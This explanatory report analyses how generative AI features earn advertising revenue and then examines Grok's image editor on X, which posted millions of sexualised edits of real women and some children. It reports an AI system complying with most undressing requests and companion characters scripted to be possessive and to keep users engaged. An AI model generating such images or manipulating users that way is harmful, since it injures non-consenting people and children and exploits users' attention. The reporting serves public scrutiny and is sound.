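# AI features on advertising-funded platforms: how popularity becomes ad revenue, and what that does to harm prevention

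## How use of a feature becomes advertising revenue

An advertising-funded platform is an online service that people use for free and that makes money by showing them ads. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, X and Google Search all get much or nearly all of their income from advertising. Since 2023 their owners have added generative AI features, which produce text, images or video on request. These include chatbots, image editors, video generators and, more recently, agents that do tasks such as shopping. Critics of these launches often argue that a company whose business model depends on attention will release whatever holds attention and worry about harm afterwards. Whether they are right depends partly on how much advertising revenue the features bring in, because a very popular feature can still bring in little or none.

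Advertisers pay for attention because they hope to turn some of it into sales. Some pay for each impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person, and others pay for a result such as a click. Either way, the platform can calculate what it earns on average per impression, and it earns more when people scroll for longer because it shows them more ads. When a subscriber on a flat monthly fee spends more time on a service, the company earns nothing extra right away and may have to pay for more computing, although people who use a service a lot are also less likely to cancel. Subscription businesses and companies trying to impress investors also want more users, so pursuing growth is not enough to show that a company has an advertising motive.

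### The revenue identity

Four quantities multiply to give a platform's advertising revenue:

*Ad revenue = users × time per user × ad load × price per ad*

Ad load is the number of ads per unit of use, such as a minute, a post or a chat reply. Price per ad is the average amount advertisers pay for an impression, and an auction among them usually sets it. Multiplying the first three quantities gives the total number of impressions, so revenue equals impressions times price. A 1% rise in any one of the four quantities raises revenue by 1% if the others stay the same.

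Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, is a good company to check this on because it earns almost all its money from ads and publishes the growth of both impressions and price every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising supplied $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Impressions rose 10% on the year and the average price per ad rose 14%, which together imply a rise in ad revenue of about 25% (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025) gives the year-earlier figure as $50.08 billion, so ad revenue grew 25.9%, which Meta reported as 26%. Rounding accounts for the gap, since increases of 10.4% in impressions and 14.0% in price would be published as 10% and 14% but multiply to 25.9%.

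The two earlier quarters of 2026 fit just as closely. The impression and price figures come from Meta's first-quarter release (2026) and second-quarter release (2026). The second-quarter release also gives ad revenue for the half-year, and subtracting the second quarter's revenue leaves $55.0 billion for the first.

| Quarter of 2026 | Impressions | Price per ad | The two multiplied | Actual ad revenue growth |
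|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +19% | +12% | +33.3% | +32.9% |
| Second | +14% | +12% | +27.7% | +27.5% |
| Third | +10% | +14% | +25.4% | +25.9% |

The columns have to agree because the average price is revenue divided by impressions, and this relationship helps show where growth came from. Very little of the growth came from new people. Meta (2025) counted 3.54 billion daily users across its apps in September 2025, and *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives 3.64 billion a year later, a rise of 3%. Impressions per daily user must therefore have risen by about 7%. Meta attributes the growth in impressions to users, engagement and adjustments to ad load, but it publishes neither total time spent nor ad load, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 7% came from people staying longer and how much from Meta showing more ads per minute.

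Dividing $63.06 billion by 3.64 billion daily users gives revenue of about $17 per user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day. That average includes users of WhatsApp, where Meta has only recently begun to show ads, and users in countries where ads sell for less. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that revenue per user across the apps comes to hundreds of dollars a year in the United States. The world average is roughly $69 a year at the third quarter's rate. Zuckerberg's remark appears in a Chinese translation of the earnings call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

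### Five routes from an AI feature to that revenue

The most direct route is to put ads inside the feature, for instance under a chatbot's reply. The feature then has its own user time, ad load and ad price, like any other part of the app. Companies often build up an audience before they do this. Threads, Meta's rival to X, had passed 500 million monthly users by the time Meta finished extending ads there worldwide, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). A feature that carries no ads today may therefore still be intended to carry them later, and it is hard for an outsider to tell from its early design.

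A feature without ads can also get people to spend more time elsewhere in the app. Someone edits a photograph with an AI tool and posts it, friends comment, and they all scroll past ads in the feed. The company earns revenue from those ads but will not attribute any of it to the editing tool in its accounts.

Generative tools also produce more content to place ads beside. Zuckerberg said on the same call that Meta's new image and video generators would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the posts people now see from friends and from creators they do not follow. But Facebook and Instagram already hold far more posts than anyone could look at, so an additional clip earns money only if it keeps somebody watching longer than the clip it replaced would have.

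The fourth route raises the price of ads without requiring users to spend more time on the platform. People tell chatbots what they plan to buy, where they are travelling and what worries them, and each of these facts can serve as an ad targeting signal (information that helps choose which ad to show). If a shop can afford $40 in advertising for each sale and one impression in 1,000 leads to a sale, it can bid up to 4 cents for an impression. If better targeting raises that rate to one in 800, the shop can bid 5 cents for the same $40 per sale. The gain can apply to every ad a chatbot user sees in Meta's apps. According to 东方财富网, Zuckerberg told investors in October that users of Muse, Meta's personal agent, could connect it to their other Meta apps to make content and ads more personal.

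Finally, a feature can bring in new users or bring back old ones. At Meta's average revenue per daily user, a million more daily users would bring in about $17 million a quarter. The real figure is probably lower, because India is now Meta's largest market by users, as Hutchinson notes, and much of the company's growth in impressions comes from regions where an impression earns less than average.

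A subscription service would also want its chatbot to attract new people and keep them coming back. But only a company that sells advertising has reason to place ads in the replies or use the conversation to choose ads elsewhere. Plans to do either are therefore much better evidence of an advertising motive than a chart of rising use.

### What comes off the sum

If a feature adds 1% to the time people spend in Meta's apps while ad load and price stay the same, ad revenue also rises by 1%, or about $630 million a quarter based on the third-quarter figure. This is the most the feature could be worth if it raises revenue only through extra time. The table shows several deductions from this amount, using illustrative assumptions. Meta publishes none of these rates.

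| Step | Assumption | Change per quarter | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 1% more time, same ad load and price | +$630 million | $630 million |
| Displacement | 40% of it replaces other use of the apps | −$252 million | $378 million |
| Lower prices | Price falls 0.3% for each 1% rise in impressions | −$114 million | $264 million |
| Inference cost | A tenth of daily users make five requests a day at 0.1 cent each | −$167 million | $97 million |
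| Lost advertisers | Revenue equal to 0.1% of the total leaves | −$63 million | $34 million |
| Legal cost | A 1% chance each quarter of a $2.4 billion charge | −$24 million | $10 million |

Displacement is use of the new feature that replaces use of another part of the service. The table assumes that the feature carries as many ads as whatever it replaces. If it carries none, as is common for a new chatbot, and doesn't increase time spent elsewhere, its popularity lowers ad revenue instead of raising it, because it draws people away from ads. Meta would lose 0.4% of the time people spend on parts of the service with ads, worth about $252 million a quarter, before computing costs.

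Adding impressions can lower ad prices, because advertisers' budgets do not grow just because people scroll more. The lower price applies to existing ads as well as new ones, so a drop of 0.18% is enough to remove $114 million. If price fell by 1% for each 1% of added impressions, nearly all of the gain would disappear. Meta's results are compatible with some effect of this kind. In the fourth quarter of 2025 Meta reported impressions up 18% and price up only 6%, while in the third quarter of 2026 impressions grew more slowly and price faster. But changes in the economy and in the quality of ad selection over the same months could also explain the difference. Some of the downward pressure on the average price also does not reduce Meta's revenue. The company said in both the second and third quarters that impressions on lower-priced surfaces and in lower-priced regions had held the average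 down, but an extra ad sold at a low price still adds revenue.

Generative features differ most from older social media products in their inference cost, the computing cost of each output. Showing one more post on an older product costs next to nothing. In the example, the feature loses money if a request costs more than about 0.16 cents, even before counting lost advertisers or legal costs. A short text reply from a small model may cost less than that, while a video or an agent working for several minutes is likely to cost far more. Zuckerberg said in October that Muse uses a great deal of computing for now and that Meta expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year, according to 东方财富网. A tenfold improvement would cut the $167 million in the table to about $17 million.

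The full cost to Meta of running a chatbot includes the electricity, the chips, and the money Meta could have made by using the same machines to improve its ad selection or by renting them out. Finance chief Susan Li told investors in July that Meta was short of computing capacity and still had profitable uses for more of it in its core business. Zuckerberg added that outsiders were offering considerably more for Meta's computing than Meta had paid.

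Advertisers may leave if they fear their ads will appear beside offensive material, a concern the industry calls brand safety. The platform usually loses less than the departing advertisers used to spend, because the next-highest bidder takes each vacant slot at a somewhat lower price. A platform that relies on a few hundred large brands has fewer replacement bidders than one with millions of small advertisers, so a boycott can cost it much more than the 0.1% assumed here.

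Legal costs are hard to include in a quarterly calculation because they are rare, late and very large. Meta set aside the $2.4 billion in the table for legal proceedings in the second quarter of 2026. In the third, it took a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Using that charge in the last row instead of the $2.4 billion would turn the remaining $10 million into a loss of about $65 million. The charge equals almost sixteen quarters of the $630 million gain before any deductions. It arose from social media use in general, so it does not measure the liability that an AI feature creates, but it indicates how large a claim over harm to users can become.

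Meta's accounts for 2026 show that profit can fall while ad revenue grows. Total revenue rose from $56.3 billion in the first quarter to $60.8 billion in the second and $64.6 billion in the third, while operating income fell from $22.9 billion to $18.8 billion and then $13.0 billion. Third-quarter costs were 68% higher than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, calculates that third-quarter operating income would have been $22.9 billion without the settlement, so the legal charge explains most of the drop. Spending on data centres and servers mainly affects cash flow. Capital expenditure reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year before, and free cash flow fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter to minus $2.1 billion in the third.

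### How companies decide to launch

A company about to launch a feature knows few of the quantities in the table, so it usually relies on an A/B test, which gives the feature to a random group of users and compares them with users who did not get it. Because the groups are random, a difference in average behaviour larger than chance would produce is very likely due to the feature. The team picks a measure it wants to raise, such as time spent or the share of people who return the next day. It also picks guardrail metrics, such as crashes, ad revenue or user complaints, which the feature must not worsen by more than a set amount. If the target measure rises and the guardrail metrics stay within their limits, the company releases the feature to more people, often in stages.

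Even tiny effects in such tests can matter commercially. Li described one change to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, as Meta's largest improvement from a single release, and it raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. The 1% in the worked example looks high by comparison.

Common behaviour is much easier to measure than rare harm. If the standard deviation of time spent across users equals its average, a test needs about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% increase at the usual 5% significance level. If a serious harm normally affects one user in 100,000 during the test, and a feature makes it 50% more common, detecting that change takes about 7.8 million people in each group, fifty times as many. If only one victim in ten reports the harm, it takes 78 million. Meta has enough users to run a test of that size, but a team that has already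 found a 1% gain in time spent has little reason to wait for the larger test.

The wording of the guardrail also affects which features launch. One possible rule blocks a launch if the test finds a statistically significant worsening. A test too small to detect the harm will then usually let the feature through, and the company may take the lack of evidence as a sign that the feature is harmless. A stricter rule requires the test to rule out any worsening beyond a set amount, so a feature is blocked by default if its test is too small. Testing under the stricter rule takes longer and delays some harmless features, which is presumably why product teams do not apply it to everything.

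Short tests also make slow harms hard to detect. A two-week test can show that people talk to a chatbot more often, but not whether some of them have come to depend on it a year later. It will also end long before a regulator opens a case or an advertiser reconsiders its budget. Companies can withhold the feature from a small group of users for many months and keep comparing them with everyone else, but they have to plan this in advance and accept that the group will go without a product the company believes in.

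People who do not use the feature are the hardest to protect in this way. Suppose that 1% of accounts receive an image editor, and some of their owners use it for nudification, altering photographs of real people so that they appear undressed. If the victims are spread evenly over the platform, 99% of those with accounts are in the group without the editor. Complaints per account then rise by the same amount in both groups, so comparing the groups does not reveal the harm. Victims who have no account appear in neither group. The platform could instead count, for example, how many sexualised images of real people each thousand users of the editor produce, but someone would have to think of the harm before the test began.

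The same weakness can make a feature look more profitable than it is. Advertisers spend one budget across both groups, so if the feature creates more ad space, prices fall in both groups and comparing them misses much of the drop. In the worked example, such a test could show close to the $378 million left after displacement, when the real figure after lower prices is $264 million.

### Ranking AI and generative features

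When Meta tells investors that AI is improving its advertising results, it mostly means the systems that choose which posts and ads each person sees. These ranking systems are older than chatbots, and users hardly notice them. Li said that in the second quarter of 2026, new models for understanding users and ranking ads raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that advertisers want, by 15.7%. Li did not give the baseline for those figures. 东方财富网 reports that in the third quarter, relevance improvements increased viewing time on Instagram Reels by more than 4%, and a new way of finding candidate posts on Facebook increased Reels viewing there by 1%. Later in October, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) covered a further account by Meta of how AI improvements lead to clicks and conversions.

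Meta's new Generative Recommender selects from existing ads, though its name could suggest that it creates them. Meta calls it generative because it uses methods from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict the best ad for each person. Meta also shares the signals that its language models extract from Instagram posts with the teams that enforce its content rules, so better ranking technology can also help prevent harm.

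Generative tools for advertisers fall between the two categories. More than nine million small businesses had used at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads by mid-2026. Revenue passing through Advantage+, Meta's automated system for running campaigns, reached an annualised rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of more than $75 billion. Much of that money would probably have gone to Meta anyway through campaigns that people set up by hand. According to EconoTimes, Meta has also said that businesses following its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost and raised their ad spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that did not. That comparison is weaker evidence than an A/B test because businesses that are already growing may be quicker to try the assistant.

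Meta mostly reports usage for the generative features that ordinary users see. The number of people talking to its Meta AI assistant each day rose 60% after Meta rebuilt it around a new model in 2026, and time per user doubled from April to October. Meta gave investors no revenue figure for the assistant on its July call, and none for Muse in October. It said AI recommendations and ad systems contributed to the third quarter's 26% growth, but didn't say how much. The gains it has measured come overwhelmingly from ranking, and Meta would keep nearly all of them if it restricted an image generator or made a chatbot more cautious with teenagers.

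## Grok's image editor on X: launch, surge and restriction

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. By late 2025 xAI also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and that December it added Grok's image editor to X. Within two weeks people had used the editor to make millions of sexualised pictures, many of them altered photographs of real women and some showing children. X sells both ads and subscriptions, and xAI was competing for investors' money, so a rise in use could have increased revenue from both and helped xAI attract investment.

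### The push for usage in 2025

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, published in the Washington Post in February 2026. They report that Musk was constantly at xAI after he left his government post in May 2025, and that he pressed staff to make Grok more popular. Grok was then dozens of places below OpenAI's ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps. Musk repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent conversing with the chatbot. Unlike a count of daily users, which includes each person once, this metric also rises when the same person talks for longer, whatever the conversation is about.

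Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, an anime-style AI companion. The Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website in which xAI instructed the character to be jealous and possessive and to expect the user's complete adoration. xAI told other companions to leave people "wanting more right now" and to bring up a question or a story if the conversation stalled. Sexual content was part of the appeal. xAI asked staff who worked on training data to sign a waiver accepting exposure to explicit material, and asked job candidates whether they would be comfortable with such work.

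xAI also changed how it trained its models. It had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they labelled examples, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that precaution, according to two people. Someone who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress a person in a photograph from the spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one employee's impression, but it suggests that people inside the company could see the problem more than six months before the surge.

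For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team was responsible for preventing major harms such as help with cyberweapons. X's own safety staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and they had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's main defence against child sexual abuse material was to compare uploads with a database of known illegal images, which would not include newly generated ones. In early December, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

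The evidence is uneven. The companions' instructions come from verified code, while the accounts of the metric and of the ignored warnings each come from two people, some of them anonymous. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

There were also public warnings. In June 2025 an X post about Grok undressing women in photographs received more than 27 million views. In August a coalition of fifteen groups asked the authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and video. The coalition's leader repeated the request on January 5 in Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), noting that in August the tool was still part of a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use a real photograph.

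### How the December design spread images

The new version removed much of that friction. Musk promoted it on December 25. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures in people's posts, and anyone could press it and type the change they wanted. X neither asked nor notified the person who had posted the picture. PiunikaWeb (2025) adds that edits could be posted as replies to the original, and that people had no way to opt out.

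Users could also reply to someone's post, tag the Grok account and ask it to alter the image. The account then published the result in the same thread. Most requests seem to have been made this way. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images between December 25 and January 1, and found that 95% of mentions of the account were replies to other people's posts (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

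On X, Grok's account posted the picture in the thread, whereas a person using an ordinary image generator makes a picture in private and then decides whether and where to share it. Everyone reading the thread saw the picture and that the request had worked, and could make a request of their own in seconds for free. Each image was also a new post for people to look at, answer or condemn. Angry replies count as engagement, as admiring ones do, and push a post in front of more people.

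If each image prompts an average of *k* further requests, and *k* is below 1, one original request leads to 1/(1 − *k*) images in total, which is two images if *k* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the chain keeps growing until people lose interest or somebody intervenes. In a private chat window nobody else sees the result, so *k* is close to zero. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore produce far more abusive images on a public network than in a separate app, even if the same proportion of users were inclined to abuse it.

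The person in the photograph had the least control over the edit. She might never have used Grok, and might learn of the edit only when it appeared under her own post. To get it removed, she had to report it to X, and some victims said X never answered their reports (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

### Two counts of the images

The number of images that Grok's account posted on X rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article that used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about fourteen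 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

The earlier nine days include most of the first week of the "Edit Image" button, so the button alone did not cause the surge. Musk's posts gave people an example to copy, and the public replies supplied thousands more. Sexualised use was already common when he posted. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 53% of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1 contained people in minimal attire. Six of those eight days came before Musk's posts, though the sample may include more images from the busier days at the end.

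Conger and colleagues estimated how many of the images were sexualised, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, made a separate estimate.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the estimate | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Total images | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Random sample of 20,000 |
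| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The Times used one AI model to pick out images containing women and a second to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Center counted an image as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It used AI to help classify its sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 qualified, and scaled that result up to 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

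Much of the gap between 41% and 65% comes from who was counted. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, and 81% of 53% is 43%, close to the Times figure of 41%. The Times also calls its estimate conservative.

Sampling error has little effect on the Center's overall total, because a random sample of 20,000 puts the share within about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for children is less precise. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show a child, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the total. That range does not account for mistakes in judging age from a picture. Bouchaud's finding that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger is not comparable, because it includes images that were not sexualised.

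Both totals come from classifying each finished picture, which doesn't show whether the person in it was real or had agreed, so neither is a count of victims. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, noticed that a sizable part of the visible traffic came from adult performers asking Grok to alter their own photographs for publicity. But both totals leave out images people made privately in the Grok app and on its website.

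Even the lower estimate, which works out at about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour, is far above anything earlier. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh tracked the account for a day in early January and found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Nolan reports Oh's comparison with the five other leading websites for such material, which averaged 79 an hour.

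### Record engagement and the first restrictions

xAI was slow to say anything. On January 2 its silence was the subject of Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026). News reports had quoted an apology posted by the Grok account, but the chatbot had generated that text because a user asked for it, so it is no evidence of what anyone at the company knew or regretted. Musk then wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

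On January 6 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. Social Media Today found that the record covered only Apple devices that had passed an optional security check and confirmed a phone number with a major carrier. News of the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was also filling social media at about that time. The editor probably added to the surge, since each of its images was a post people could reply to, but Bier's claim does not show how much.

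Musk wrote or reshared at least 30 posts praising Grok's features and growing user base on January 7 and 8, by Indicator's count. By then Grok was topping app store rankings in several countries. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period in December.

X imposed the first restriction on January 8 to 9, two or three days after Bier's announcement, limiting image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reported that people without a subscription, which cost $8 a month, received a reply inviting them to "subscribe to unlock these features". The stated reason was that anonymous users had been abusing the tool, whereas subscribers have payment details on file. A spokesperson for the British prime minister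 said X had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that users could avoid being identified by giving false details and using temporary payment methods, and that the change did not alter the model itself.

Conger and colleagues found that the limit greatly reduced the number of images. Even a small price interrupts the imitation that made the public design spread, because most people who see a picture can no longer respond with another. But X was rationing the tool by willingness to pay, which has no obvious connection with whether the person in the photograph consented.

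X announced two further restrictions on January 14, in a statement quoted by Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. It stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users including subscribers. It also blocked the generation of such images within X, but only in places where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok the weekend before, Britain's media regulator had opened an inquiry on January 12, and California had announced another earlier on January 14.

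Some filtering seems to have begun before the announcement. In a follow-up dated January 20, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. A paywall should reduce the number of images, but it would reduce the share only if subscribers made much milder requests than everyone else. More likely, xAI had made the system refuse more requests, which would mean it could do this within about a week of deciding to.

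The restrictions applied mainly to the public account. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok app and website still generated sexual content in private, as did AI Forensics. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Failure, tolerance or intent

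Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. He said the system was supposed to refuse anything illegal, but "adversarial hacking" sometimes produced something unexpected, which the company then fixed at once. In a November 2026 statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the company similarly blamed people who had broken its terms of service and worked hard to get round its safeguards, and said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards.

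Some of what happened looks like ordinary failure. The safety team was tiny, nobody at X was sure whom to call, and the image-matching system could not recognise new pictures. But hacking cannot explain most of the images. If between 41% and 65% of everything the account published was sexualised, users were mostly getting what they asked for from a system that allowed it. Musk's remark about naked images of minors was narrower than the complaint, since the Center had counted pictures of children in underwear, swimwear and sexual poses.

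The evidence that xAI tolerated a known risk is much stronger. Before the company gave the tool to every account, X's safety staff had warned management, the coalition had written to the authorities, and users had flagged the behaviour publicly in June. Other AI companies had placed strict limits on altering pictures of real people, so xAI had working examples to follow. xAI introduced its first restriction eight or nine days after the surge began and its second after two weeks, while its executives publicised record use.

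According to its January 14 statement, X blocked the generation of such images only where they were illegal, which suggests it was willing to allow them elsewhere. This fits Musk's description of Grok's operating principle, which was to obey the laws of each country or state. A company that cared mainly about the people in the photographs would have applied the block everywhere.

Intent to profit is harder to establish. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued over the images, and both allege such intent. In its complaint, Virginia accuses the company of having seen "a market opportunity for more profits", according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Oregon describes Grok Imagine's "Spicy" mode, which turned AI-generated images into sexualised video clips, as part of an effort to stand out from competitors and attract users. No court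 has decided either case. The Post independently reported that the company loosened its rules on sexual material while pressing for more use, which supports part of the states' claims. Indicator also cites a CNN report that, at a meeting shortly before the surge, Musk expressed frustration with the restrictions on Grok's image and video tools.

A company can want sexual content to bring in users without wanting images of people who had not consented. The images Musk posted on December 31 were of himself and a rocket, and he later said that Grok should allow nudity only of imaginary adults. The company may have wanted an edgy product and recklessly given too little thought to who would appear in the pictures. That explanation fits the evidence at least as well as a plan to profit from abuse.

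The evidence also doesn't point to advertising in particular. Former employees described pressure to make Grok more popular and to catch up with ChatGPT, but Siddiqui and colleagues report nothing about selling more ads. User active seconds measured time spent with the chatbot, so it fits a subscription or investor motive as well as an advertising one. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies were trying to show growing user bases and products that people might pay for. The January paywall fits a subscription motive better than an advertising one, since it reduced the number of public posts X could place ads beside and encouraged people to subscribe. However, several governments were threatening action, so X may have had little choice but to accept the loss of traffic.

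In March 2026, prosecutors in Paris told American authorities that someone might have orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, according to Fortune (2026). Musk answered with an insult, which News Central TV's *France Probes Musk Over X Deepfake Controversy* quotes. To prove their suspicion, prosecutors would need evidence that somebody planned the outrage. Musk's posts about growth show only that he was glad to use the attention once it came.

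### The editor since January

X continued to offer image editing with Grok after the restrictions. On April 7 Bier introduced a photo editor in the window where people write their posts. It has tools for drawing and blurring, and Grok can edit pictures from text instructions. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* contrasts this with the earlier practice of tagging Grok under anyone's post. People use the new editor before they publish a picture, so a stranger's photograph is no longer the natural starting point and the result does not automatically appear beneath the original. According to AInauten's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*, X also added an unannounced setting that lets people block Grok from modifying pictures they upload.

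Grok's own website still hosted sexual deepfakes in June, when *Wired* found dozens depicting celebrities and an American elected official, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that a month later xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. The lawsuit is consistent with Musk's position in January that whoever makes the request is responsible.

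The company, which SpaceX bought early in 2026 and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, now says that automated classifiers check every request before Grok generates an image and every image afterwards, and that it acts against offending accounts and notifies the police. If these safeguards work as stated, they are much stronger than those X's safety staff described in 2025. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested the tool shortly before the state sued.

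According to Oregon's complaint, X and xAI sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such material in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. The 88% rise could reflect a wave of abuse, but reports also increase when a company looks harder, and X had every reason to do so that January. Oregon also says that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted from 2025 onwards were initially actionable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

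Baltimore had already sued in March, and three teenagers are bringing a class action over images made from their photographs. The Virginia and Oregon cases remained unresolved in early December. Both states rely on consumer protection law and argue that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, which would make the December design a violation regardless of what the company had promised. Both states want court orders against further violations and want the companies to hand over any gains tied to past ones.

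## What Grok's surge earned and cost X

X published no accounts during the surge. But SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, which required it to file a prospectus with several years of results. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) groups X and Grok into one division, the AI segment. The segment's results for January to March cover most of the surge and the restrictions that followed, so they can help test whether Grok's popularity became advertising revenue.

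### Ads down, subscriptions up

Ad revenue in that quarter was $100 million lower than a year earlier, while revenue from Grok and X subscriptions was $177 million higher. Engadget's *We just got our first real look* (2026) gives the quarter's ad revenue as $343 million, which implies a 23% fall from about $443 million.

| AI segment, first quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | About $443 million | $343 million | −$100 million |
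| Subscriptions, data licensing and other AI services | About $284 million | $475 million | +$191 million |
| Total revenue | $727 million | $818 million | +$91 million |
| Operating loss | $936 million | $2,469 million | +$1,533 million |

The larger loss comes mainly from the chips and data centres that SpaceX uses to develop Grok, and has little to do with image editing.

X's head of product had announced record engagement on January 6. If people used X at least as much in the quarter as they had a year before, then by the revenue identity, ad revenue could only have fallen because X showed fewer ads per minute or sold them for less. X also books ad revenue only when someone engages with an ad in the way the advertiser has chosen to pay for. When an advertiser pays for clicks, X earns nothing from a person absorbed in a thread of Grok pictures unless they click on the ad.

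### Why the fall in advertising does not settle the question

SpaceX blames the drop on an overhaul of X's advertising system, which it says temporarily hurt sales. The drop is also measured against the year before, so it reflects everything that changed at X between early 2025 and early 2026. Isolating the image editor's effect would require knowing what X's ad revenue would have been without it.

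A gain from the surge could easily be too small to see in these totals. At the first quarter's average rate, X earned about $3.8 million a day from advertising, or $34 million over the nine busiest days of the surge. Suppose the images raised ad revenue by 10% on each of those days, which would be a very large effect for one feature. X would have gained $3.4 million, or 1% of the quarter's advertising, and a rebuild that cost tens of millions would hide a gain of that size. We therefore can't conclude from the accounts that the surge earned nothing from ads, but they suggest that nine days of extra attention were worth little to X unless people came back afterwards.

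Second-quarter results offer a partial check on the company's explanation. Ad revenue rose 7% from the first quarter to $367 million, and finance chief Bret Johnsen credited the new ad system, according to Engadget. But the first quarter is usually the weakest of the year for advertising, so some increase was likely anyway. MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026) reports that revenue was still $83 million, or 18%, lower than in the same quarter of 2025. Engadget's lower year-earlier figure implies a fall of 14%, while Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* puts the fall at nearly 20%. By any of these figures, the percentage decline was still more than half as large as the first quarter's. Either the rebuild did lasting damage or something else also held sales down.

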